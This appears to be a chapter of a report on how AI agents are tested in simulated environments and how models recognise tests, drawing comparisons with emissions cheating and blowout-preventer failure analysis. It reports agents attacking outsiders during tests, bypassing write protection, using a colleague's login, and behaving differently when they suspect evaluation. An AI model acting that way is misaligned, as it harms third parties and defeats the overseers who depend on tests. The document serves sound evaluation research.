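OpenAI's chat forecasts needed only one new reply to each recorded conversation. An agent, however, works in a loop. To fix a bug, it opens a file, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the result and decides what to do next. A typical task can involve hundreds of steps.

The simulated results of these steps have to agree with each other. If the agent deletes a file at step 10, the file must still be missing at step 200. Even if each simulated result had only a 1 per cent chance of containing an obvious mistake, a run of 200 steps would contain at least one about 87 per cent of the time.

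A hardware-in-the-loop simulator has to stay consistent too, but it returns only a fixed set of signals, such as pressures and valve positions. An agent can request almost any file, web page or database entry, so nobody can list the possible responses in advance.

### Live systems and sealed ones

Letting the agent act on real systems is the easiest way to get realistic results, but the test itself can then do the harm it is meant to predict, such as leaking confidential data. The alternative is a sandbox, a software environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching anything outside it. A sandbox is safer, but developers can rarely rebuild everything the agent would meet in real use.

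A test of an untrusted AI system has to limit the harm it can do, while a useful deployment has to let it affect the world. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that better engineering cannot fully remove this conflict. A capable system could look for differences between testing and deployment, and it could misbehave even if it recognised only some real settings. The argument is strongest for a system that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it. A sealed test can still reveal a lot about an agent that makes honest mistakes.

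Two incidents in July 2026 showed how tests can harm outsiders. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes coordinated without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) examines this incident. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence of resulting harm.

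AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and show what they could do. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It now requires a specific reason for granting access and is adding finer network controls and live monitoring.

AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on 100 invented cybersecurity exercises with no internet connection. Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model behind most of the unauthorised actions, tried to attack an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent. But in 89 per cent of its runs, Astra's written reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated, so the 32 per cent figure is a poor guide to its behaviour on a real network.

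### OpenAI's tool simulator

Williams and colleagues looked for a compromise in which the test runs whatever it safely can and a language model, called the tool simulator, makes up the remaining results. They tried it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had originally done the tasks. GPT-5.5 redid the last part of each one, with a separate copy of GPT-5.4 as the tool simulator.

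A simulator given only the conversation has to guess what every file contains, so the researchers gave it four aids. One was the original record of the task. If GPT-5.5 issued the same command as GPT-5.4 had, the simulator could return the recorded result, and it could adapt that result for a similar command. The record also included real failures, such as a lost connection. Agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly, and testers would miss this behavior if the simulator always reported success. The record is less useful once the new model's actions differ from those of the old one.

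The simulator also had a container, an isolated computing environment, with a copy of the code as it stood at the time of the task. It could run many of the agent's commands there and return the actual output. For other commands, it could search a database of results from past tasks for examples of a tool's usual output.

Finally, the simulator had read-only access to network services. For example, it could look up the real entry when an agent checked a colleague's calendar, but it would have to invent the confirmation if the agent then cancelled a meeting.

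To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending in 11.6 per cent of pairs without the aids and in 49.5 per cent with all four, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Each aid appeared to help by itself, and combining them helped more.

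### What 49.5 per cent means

The judge identified the real ending in 88.4 per cent of pairs when the simulator had no aids, so it was capable of the task. The aids must have removed most of the clues it was using. A stronger judge, or an engineer who knew the code, might still have found other clues.

The simulator and the judge were also versions of the same model, so both could make the same mistakes about what a tool's output looks like. The researchers had tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds, while also strengthening the judge. An independent check of any calibrated model needs something that wasn't used to calibrate it, which here would be a different judge.

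A believable simulated result can also be false. Suppose an agent's change breaks a program on a remote machine, and the simulator cannot run that program. The real tests fail, but the simulated output shows them passing. Both results look normal, so the judge can only guess which is real, and the pair contributes to a score near 50 per cent. The agent could still behave quite differently after the simulated result, because it can announce success instead of having to deal with a failure.

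Comparing the agent's behaviour with simulated and real tools is therefore a better check. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own recorded tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those with real tools. This is closer to what engineers mean by validation, but the original record helps the simulator most when a model repeats its own tasks. Agreement is less certain for a new model that works differently.

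### One model as user and environment

Petri, the tool that Sheahan and Carroll compared with public chat data, does not need a record. Anthropic released it in October 2025, and *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make audits more realistic.

An evaluator gives an auditor model a short instruction, such as to find out whether another model will cheat on an impossible programming task. The auditor writes the tested model's instructions, defines its tools, plays the user and makes up the result of every action. If one approach fails, the auditor can go back and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript for various kinds of misbehaviour.

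This requires few resources, and the tested model cannot damage a real system, but the auditor can make mistakes that a real computer would not. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes suspiciously convenient tools and results that looked obviously fake. The team built a scaffold, a fixed set of instructions and tools that imitates Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They then had the auditor recreate tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code.

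Given a real session and a recreated one, most of the tested models did no better than chance at identifying the recreation. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. But the models could distinguish real sessions from scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research.

Souly and colleagues therefore separate the realism of the environment from the realism of the task. Better tools make only the environment more realistic. If an agent almost never has an opportunity to commit sabotage in ordinary work, such an opportunity looks like a test, however convincing the files are.

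### Attempts to raise the realism score

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a score called the realism win rate. A judge model compares an audit with real transcripts, one at a time, and the score is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge mistakes the audit for the real transcript.

Giving Petri's auditor a library of real instructions, tool definitions and code raised the average score from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent across 50 audits involving impossible programming tests. In a scenario where a model learned that it would soon be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, the score stayed near zero even with the library. Rewriting that scenario in more detail raised the score to 15.0 per cent, and adding the library raised it to 19.3 per cent.

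The judge caused part of the problem because, when comparing real conversations with each other, it tended to misclassify harmful ones as tests. An accurate environment can therefore score low because the situation it simulates is unusual. Scores also depend on which judge and which real transcripts researchers use, so they are not directly comparable across studies.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried using more computation for each of the auditor's actions. The auditor drafts four versions of a message or tool result. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and they repeat this once. The copy then chooses the version that looks most like real use.

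Their other method, DISH, runs the tested model inside the real software of a coding agent, such as Claude Code, instead of an imitation. Petri still controls what the model sees. The table gives realism win rates in per cent.

| Tested model | Petri, 149 scenarios | With criticism and revision | Petri, coding scenarios | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
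| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

Every score rose, although chance could explain the gains from DISH for Opus 4.8 and Gemini. Each model judged its own audits, so a low score may reflect a better judge as well as a worse simulation. Even when the team recreated 50 ordinary coding tasks, neither method alone raised the score of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20 per cent. AISI's scaffold did better with older models, which suggests that an environment good enough for one generation of models may not be for the next, though the two studies also differ in method.

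Making an audit more realistic can also change what it tests. For GPT-5.5, a measure of how closely the audits followed their original instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Misbehaviour scores rose for the other three models but fell for GPT-5.5. The revised audits were longer and subtler and no longer contained the blunt situations that had provoked GPT-5.5 into drastic action, so some of the change in scores came from the change in the test.

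Other studies also show no simple link between realism and behaviour. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated, even though the realism score rose sevenfold. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the misbehaviour an auditor draws out can depend on the material it receives. Developers therefore cannot assume that unrealistic audits consistently overstate or understate the danger.

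The best use of extra computation depends on the developer's purpose. When Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, which took roughly as much computation as the revision method, it found more serious misbehaviour but in less believable situations. Longer audits suit a developer who wants a list of possible faults, while a developer worried that models behave well only in tests has more reason to spend the computation on realism. The researchers had people check the judge that looks for models saying they suspect a test, but nobody has validated the model judgments behind the realism scores.

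### Continuing a real session

An evaluator can start with a real agent session instead of inventing the whole situation. LURE, a method Ivanov and Africa published in 2026, replays the record of such a session and adds a single test request at the end. Lim and Neo (2026) point out in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* that one request cannot reveal behaviour that takes several exchanges to develop.

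Lim and Neo took 100 sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of real coding work, and had a language model choose a natural place to cut each one. An auditor then continued the session for up to three exchanges, playing the user and the tools and steering towards one of three situations. In the first, the agent needed to change a write-protected file. In the second, it could find a colleague's login details when its own had stopped working. In the third, the user only asked questions and never requested a change. They tested three models, which made 900 audits in total.

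The researchers scored 90 of these for realism. The judge rated the continued sessions more realistic in 42 per cent of comparisons. The original sessions scored 43 per cent, because they were also compared with real sessions, and audits generated from scratch by Petri scored 29 per cent. The continuations therefore looked about as real as the originals. However, the judge also read the genuine opening of each session, and the 90 audits came from only ten sessions. The result shows that a real session can still look realistic with a short invented ending, but it does not show that the ending would look real by itself.

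The models bypassed the write protection in 87 to 94 of every 100 sessions. An agent could reasonably mistake such a lock for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with an explicit rule against changing protected files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped bypassing it completely, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still did so in 13 of 100 sessions. This comparison is more convincing than any single rate because both tests used the same 100 openings and differed in only one condition.

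The models used a colleague's login in only 1% to 6% of sessions. Some of the sessions in which they didn't are weak evidence of good behaviour, because the auditor never gave the model a realistic chance to find the login details. Steering the model more forcefully would have created more chances, but it might have made the test easier to recognise.

### Running code and inventing results

A hydraulic simulator can produce a sensible answer for an untested combination of valves because it calculates the flow from physical laws. The closest equivalent for an agent is a computer that actually runs its commands. In OpenAI's container, the program and its files determine a command's output, even if no earlier agent has tried that command, and a deleted file stays deleted. The container can be more accurate than a hydraulic simulator because it runs the real code rather than an approximation.

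Outside the container, no comparable law determines the result. Past records and read-only access provide facts, but they do not establish how a colleague will answer an email or what a website will show after an order. The simulator has to rely on a language model's estimate of what usually happens, and nothing prevents it from confirming a payment while leaving the account balance unchanged.

Developers can write the rules for some parts of a simulated environment. A simulated bank can be an ordinary program that subtracts each payment from the balance, and engineers can check its arithmetic by hand. They cannot write an equally reliable program to simulate a colleague answering an email, just as makers of driving simulators have no equation for how a pedestrian will behave.

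Developers therefore have to check invented results against real ones before trusting them, as with the robot researchers' video generator. But the records are of little use to the simulator when a new agent does something no earlier agent tried, and that may be the behaviour the developer most needs to understand.

When an audit produces a worrying transcript, Anthropic considers whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. It would also help to know which results came from running code and which a model invented. If an agent misbehaves after a test fails in the container, the developer can rerun the same commands to confirm the failure, but if the agent was responding to an invented reply from a colleague, the developer first has to decide whether a real colleague might have written it.

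## When an AI system recognises the test

A blowout preventer's control computer runs the same program in a realistic simulation as it would offshore, because nothing in that program depends on whether the wellhead exists. But a language model may recognise a test and respond differently, because the text it reads can contain many clues about where it came from, and its training text includes descriptions of AI tests.

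### Volkswagen's emissions software

Ordinary machines can also recognise a test if someone designs them to. In a laboratory emissions test, a technician runs a car on rollers through a published sequence of speeds, so the wheels turn but the steering wheel hardly moves. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars checked for this pattern using the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls in full. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Seven makers of heavy diesel engines had settled a similar US case in 1998.

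Repeating the laboratory test more carefully would have produced the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting instruments in cars and driving on public roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch deliberately, so investigators could look for it in the code. A language model that behaves differently in tests probably learned to do so in training, and developers cannot simply read the rule from its weights.

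The car's software recognised a test and changed the exhaust emissions, but gave no sign that it had recognised the test. AI researchers measure separately whether a model recognises a test, whether it says so and whether it behaves differently, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it or acting on it. When they call a model "aware" of a test, they mean that its words or internal activity reflect the difference between testing and real use, not that it is conscious.

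### What a model can tell and what it says

Researchers measure a model's ability to recognise a test by showing it the record of a conversation or task and asking whether it came from a test or from real use, or by showing it one of each and asking which is which. To find unprompted remarks about testing, they have a second model search the first model's reasoning and replies. The effect on behaviour is harder to measure, because researchers have to compare the same model with and without the suspicion that it is being tested.

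Williams and colleagues used three measures for GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model labelled whole records as tests or real use. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how people oversee the model's work.

| Measure for GPT-5.2 | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
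|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the record a test | 98.9 to 100% | 5.38% |
| Model says it is in an alignment test | 1.2 to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about oversight | 0.84 to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The tests ranged from a mathematics competition to coding tasks and scenarios designed to elicit deception. The detector relied largely on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the error was often understandable, because users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

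Recognising a test matters most when the test measures how a model chooses to behave, because a model that knows a question is from an exam will usually still answer it as well as it can. If a model behaved well only when this detector would have reported a test, it would pass at least 98.9 per cent of the tests but could misbehave in almost 95 per cent of real conversations. The figures don't show that GPT-5.2 behaves this way. The detector also had an advantage over a model at work, because it read the finished record, while the model sees only what has happened so far.

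Ahlqvist and colleagues treat unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower bound on a model's awareness of the test, and recognition when asked as roughly an upper bound. The bounds are far apart for GPT-5.2, which mentioned the test in only 1.2 per cent of runs in one group of alignment tests, although the detector identified nearly all of those runs as tests.

When GPT-5.2 answered messages from its own recorded conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Even at a factor of 2.6, the detector would have labelled only about 14 per cent of the replays as tests. Real people wrote the messages, so most of the usual signs of a test are missing. But a replay can only test situations that users have already created, and few of those give the model a chance to do serious harm.

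*EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records came from tests or real use, and leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google performed well above chance. They sometimes disagreed when realistic work came with signs of a test. On one set of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 more often judged by the work itself, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often treated explicit signs of a test as decisive. One model may therefore recognise a test that another takes for real work.

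### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

Developers have to find the clues that reveal a test before they can remove them. In AISI's case study of research sabotage, Souly and colleagues compared three sets of records.

| Records | Task | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| AISI staff's own sessions with Claude Code | real | real |
| The same kinds of task, repeated in AISI's imitation of Claude Code | real | simulated |
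| Scenarios that offer a chance to sabotage safety research | invented | simulated |

If models label the repeated tasks as tests more often than they label the original sessions as tests, the simulated surroundings explain the difference. If they label the sabotage scenarios as tests more often than the repeated tasks, the task explains the difference.

The task was the main problem, both in the side-by-side comparisons described earlier and when AISI questioned the models about one record at a time. The models often said that the situation was unusually sensitive or the stakes were high. Unprompted remarks were also less common when the research was routine, such as work to improve a model's mathematics.

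With written reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3 per cent of cases across the scenarios, and a preview of Opus 4.5 in 17.1 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but AISI could not read its reasoning, so this is only weak evidence that it did not recognise the test.

The auditor can also hide a model's suspicion by accident. When a model says it may be in a test, the auditor often returns to an earlier point in the conversation and tries something else, so the final version contains fewer such remarks. The auditor may have removed the cause of the suspicion, or it may only have found a version in which the model did not voice it. AISI expects this to be a minor problem with current models, but it reports the remarks in all versions as well as those in the final one.

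### Belief in a simulation and belief in an alignment test

Awareness of being tested can distort a result in either direction. An agent that concludes its surroundings are simulated may break rules because no real person can be hurt, which makes it look more dangerous than it would be in real use. It may instead look safer if it follows the rules because it concludes that someone is testing its alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues found possible signs of both in their 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises.

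GPT-6 Astra usually said that its tool results were fabricated, which may partly explain why it attacked outsiders. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that it sometimes cited the simulation to justify an attack. Some of the flaws it pointed out were real, such as a bug in an invented puzzle for keeping out automated visitors. Others did not exist. For example, it miscounted a 64-character file fingerprint as having 63 characters and called it fake. It also described the same target as real at one point in a run and simulated at another, and sometimes attacked targets it had said were likely to be real.

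The stated belief may therefore have been an excuse for the attack rather than its cause. AISI added a sentence to the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misconduct, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra completed the most serious stage of the attack in 26 of 50 runs before the change and in 4 of 49 after it. The added sentence did not make the simulation more realistic, so disbelief in the simulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

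Tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 provide stronger evidence that a model can use the idea of a simulation as an excuse. During AISI's July incident, the model wrongly described a real programmer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools and edited the model's notes to include up to 16 indications that the programmer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they added more indications, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

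Its arguments for calling the programmer simulated were often poor. The most common was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such instructions too. Across all models, every clearly invalid argument AISI recorded supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task.

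Anthropic's later models may have improved partly because they believed their alignment was being tested. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the later models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement would remain if the models did not suspect a test.

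They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated, because models also say this in real use. They cite a rate of 0.76 per cent that OpenAI reported for its own internal work. Someone who dismissed every such case as a product of the test would have dismissed the reasoning behind the real attack in July.

### Changing the belief inside a model

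Comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of a model's belief that it is being tested, because the models differ in other ways. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) describes an experiment that instead altered this belief inside three models whose weights are public. A judge model marked passages in which each model's reasoning mentioned a test. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise the internal activity that accompanied those passages. They then found the 800 rows of weights that most closely matched the probe's pattern and edited them to strengthen or weaken that pattern.

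The edits changed what the models said as intended. On a set of harmful requests, strengthening the pattern raised the share of one model's responses that mentioned being evaluated from 17.7 to 57.9 per cent, and weakening it lowered the share to 0.8 per cent. The researchers then gave each model 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from a named university, and counted how often it complied.

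| Model | Unaltered | More aware of tests | Less aware of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 56.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 22.2% | 41.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 27.5% | 9.4% |

Qwen3 carried out twice as many harmful tasks when it did not suspect a test, so suspicion seems to have restrained it. In the other two models, more suspicion led to more harmful actions. Changes of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance, but the large ones are harder to explain that way.

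The effects may be opposite because the edit changed more than one belief. Strengthening the pattern also raised the share of harmful requests that QwQ treated as hypothetical from 32.0 to 71.2 per cent. Even before any edit, QwQ forged documents for an invented "Test University" about twice as often as for real universities. A model may be more careful when it thinks it is being examined but less careful when it thinks nothing is real, which would fit AISI's results.

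However, Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in compliance on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, or on their own set of written requests. They suspect their judge model missed cases of partial compliance. Editing hundreds of rows of weights could also affect behaviour in ways unrelated to testing.

A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, did this by adding a sentence to every prompt, and the bias fell sharply in almost every model tested. The study concludes that unspoken awareness of the test probably did not cause the original results, because a model that already suspected a test should not have reacted much to the sentence. But the sentence may also act as an instruction to be careful, so its effect is a poor measure of how ordinary suspicion affects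 a model.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites two studies with contrasting results. In one, researchers inserted or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models, and the models' answers changed little or not at all. In the other, similar edits changed how often models acted covertly. Awareness of being tested can change behaviour, but we cannot infer its effect in one test from its effect in another.

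### Recognition without a remark

System cards usually report how often a model mentions being tested, but that rate can fall for the wrong reason. Donnelly and colleagues quote figures that AISI obtained for two Anthropic models and that Anthropic published in a 2026 system card.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentions being tested unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

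A developer who tracked only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests, although it was much better at recognising them.

Frequent remarks about being tested are also a problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often.

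The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares how often Beam remarked on being tested during safety tests and during real use. The rates were similar, except in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The comparison can expose an obviously artificial test, but the report acknowledges that a lack of remarks is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

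Monitors can also miss a model's statements about simulation. AISI's software overlooked some of GPT-6 Astra's because the model's reasoning read so differently from that of earlier models. The institute now checks each message separately as well as the whole record.

Some researchers therefore look for awareness in a model's internal activity, which they can represent as a long list of numbers. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. The two prompts in each pair differed only in whether the wording suggested real use or a test. From these pairs, the researchers calculated:

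direction = average of (activity for the real-use prompt − activity for the test prompt)

A new prompt's score is how far the model's activity points in that direction. At the best layer of each of six open models, a random real prompt scored higher than a random test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Pushing the activity towards the test side also made several models mention testing more.

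But the score barely predicted which replies would mention a test. Its correlation with stated awareness never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction predicted this just as well. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness, so the internal signal might have reflected silent recognition or something unrelated. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no way to know which prompts a model had silently recognised.

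To make a model show when it believes it is being tested, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents described a family of AI models that put a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe someone is testing them. Further training removed most remarks about testing from the model's reasoning but kept the sign. When the model's instructions identified it as a member of that family, the sign appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to a well-known multiple-choice exam and in 14.8 per cent of answers to real chat messages. On the safety benchmark HarmBench, the rate was only 5 per cent, but it rose to 94.3 per cent when the instructions also said that the task was an evaluation.

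The researchers then tried to predict from the model's internal activity whether the sign would appear. They used ten linear probes, 22 versions of a method that translates internal activity into likely words, and a second model trained to answer questions about that activity. None predicted it reliably. Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case, because their model relies on conspicuous clues such as the format of an exam. A method that fails on this specially trained model might still work on an ordinary one, but nobody could confirm that without knowing what the ordinary model had recognised.

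### The limits of realism

More realistic files and tools cannot remove suspicion caused by a rare situation, and a rough calculation shows how strong that suspicion could be. Suppose that a model performs 100 million real tasks in a year, and one in a million offers an unguarded chance to sabotage safety research. Its developers also run 10,000 tests that contain such a chance. Then:

share of these situations that are tests = 10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 100) = 99%

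A model that knew these invented figures would have good reason to suspect a test whenever the chance arose, even if the simulation were perfect.

A perfect simulation would still be a valid test, however. The model would be just as suspicious in the 100 real cases, and it would behave the same way on average because it couldn't distinguish them from the tests. In the sabotage study, Souly and colleagues make a similar argument that a task that makes the model suspicious does less damage to the test if it would also make the model suspicious in real use. The damage comes from differences the model can detect. The hardware-in-the-loop tester sets a similar condition, that the controller must detect no difference between the simulation and the real equipment.

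Existing simulations fall well short of that. Attempts to improve them can also make an audit less suited to its purpose, as happened with GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced this to the model's criticisms of the audits. About 9 per cent of these took the audit's purpose into account, compared with 49 per cent of Opus 4.8's. A developer who needs to know how a model behaves in a rare emergency cannot remove the emergency to raise the realism score.

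Today's models also make mistakes when they check whether their surroundings are real. In one of AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 concluded that it had reached the real GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It reasoned that no simulation could have the site's genuine security certificate, but the certificate was also fake. Evaluators can exploit such mistakes for now, but a more capable model may make fewer of them.

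In response to the emissions scandal, the EU has required new types of car since September 2017 to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. AI developers can do something similar by comparing test results with behaviour in real use, as OpenAI did with its forecasts. If a type of misconduct is common enough to measure, a large difference would suggest that the model behaves well mainly when it recognises a test.

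Instruments in a car's exhaust work independently of the engine software, whereas an AI monitor often has to rely on the model's own account of what it did and why. Road measurements also come late: Volkswagen had been selling the affected cars in the United States for about seven years when the regulator announced its findings. But an AI agent with access to other people's computers could do serious damage within hours.

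## Rare failures and conditions the simulation leaves out

An AI system that cannot tell a test from real use may still pass because the test leaves out the conditions that would make it fail. Subsea engineers try to prevent this by listing the ways their equipment can fail and checking each one. Nobody can write a complete list for a language model, so AI evaluators mostly sample its behaviour and calculate how strong the evidence is when the sample contains no failures.

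### Listing failures in advance

A failure mode and effects analysis systematically lists the ways each part of a machine can fail and how each failure would affect the whole. BSEE commissioned three for deepwater BOPs, each done by a team from a manufacturer, a drilling contractor and an operator. ABS Consulting's *Blowout Preventer (BOP) Failure Mode Effect Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (2013) covers a BOP with six rams and one annular preventer.

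The team started with 11 functions, such as cutting the pipe and sealing the well, and worked out how the BOP could lose each one. It then went through 21 groups of equipment and listed how each could break, the likely causes, the effects, and any alarm or routine test that would reveal the fault. This gave 144 equipment failure modes, which the team ranked with a score:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

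A higher rating is worse, so a fault that is hard to find gets a high detection rating. Wear in the blind shear ram had ratings of 9, 5 and 3, for a score of 135. The highest score, 160, was for a blockage in the choke and kill lines, the pipes through which a crew circulates fluid to regain control of a well.

These scores help engineers decide what to maintain first, but they are not probabilities. The team also rated wear in the blind shear ram for a different set of effects, giving it 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 6 for detection. Those effects were more severe and the fault was harder to detect, but the score was only 120 because the team expected the fault less often.

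ABS Consulting linked the most critical failures to the difficulty of detecting them. Equipment with a hidden fault can pass a function or pressure test, and crews discover some faults only in a real emergency or when they bring the BOP up for major maintenance.

The list of failures also depends on who draws it up. According to ABS Consulting's *Summary of Blowout Preventer (BOP) Failure Mode Effect Criticality Analyses (FMECAs)* (2013), all three teams ranked blind shear ram failures among the most important. Seven other items, including connectors and subsea accumulators, were on only two of the three lists. Two of the teams studied BOPs from the same manufacturer, so some of the agreement is about one company's equipment.

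The top-scoring failures in the six-ram study are all faults in the equipment itself, such as wear, leaks and corrosion. At Macondo, the problem was the position of the pipe, which had buckled beyond the reach of the blades. An analysis that examines one component at a time can miss a condition like that, just as it can miss failures that happen only when two causes combine.

To list the ways a blowout preventer (BOP) can fail, engineers can at least start from a parts list, but AI developers have nothing comparable for a language model. For example, OpenAI could add calculator hacking to its list of misbehaviour only after a model had started doing it.

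### What a clean sample proves

If a failure has probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An evaluator who sees no failures in n conversations can calculate how high the failure rate, p, would have to be to make that result unlikely. Setting the chance of a clean sample, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to samples of different sizes and gives the chance that each would contain a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

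| Conversations tested | 95% upper bound on the rate if none fails | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10-million failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 63% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 95% |

A developer who tests a million conversations will therefore probably miss this failure, although a billion real conversations would contain about 100 cases of it. Finding no cases in the test would be consistent with as many as 3,000 in the billion real conversations.

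The bound also assumes the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. OpenAI's limit of about 3 in 100,000 for new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 is roughly seven times what the rule of three gives for the same sample size, because Williams and colleagues allowed for an imperfect audit and for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour.

Subsea engineers could never run this many tests. A shear ram would have to make 300 clean cuts in a row to show that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time. They can manage with far fewer because physical stress is continuous, so a seal that holds at 250 bar will almost certainly hold at 240.

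Software gives no such assurance because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, programs fail because of particular combinations of events, not because a measurable stress gets too high. For example, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked Phi-4, a small open language model, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million. They then tried 25 rewordings with much the same meaning, and the chance of a harmful answer to the worst of them was 19 per cent.

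### Oversampling the risky cases

A developer can find rare failures with fewer tests by including more of the situations likely to cause them, then correcting the results for that overrepresentation. Suppose that users ask an agent to delete something in 1 per cent of real conversations, and the agent deletes the wrong thing in one of every 1,000 of these. A random sample of 20,000 conversations would contain about 200 deletion requests and probably no failures. The developer instead tests 10,000 deletion requests and 10,000 other conversations.

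| | Share of real use | Share of test | Weight | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion requests | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 10 |
| Other conversations | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 |

The weight is the share of real use divided by the share of the test. The estimated failure rate in real use is then:

(10 × 0.02 + 0 × 1.98) ÷ 20,000 = 1 in 100,000

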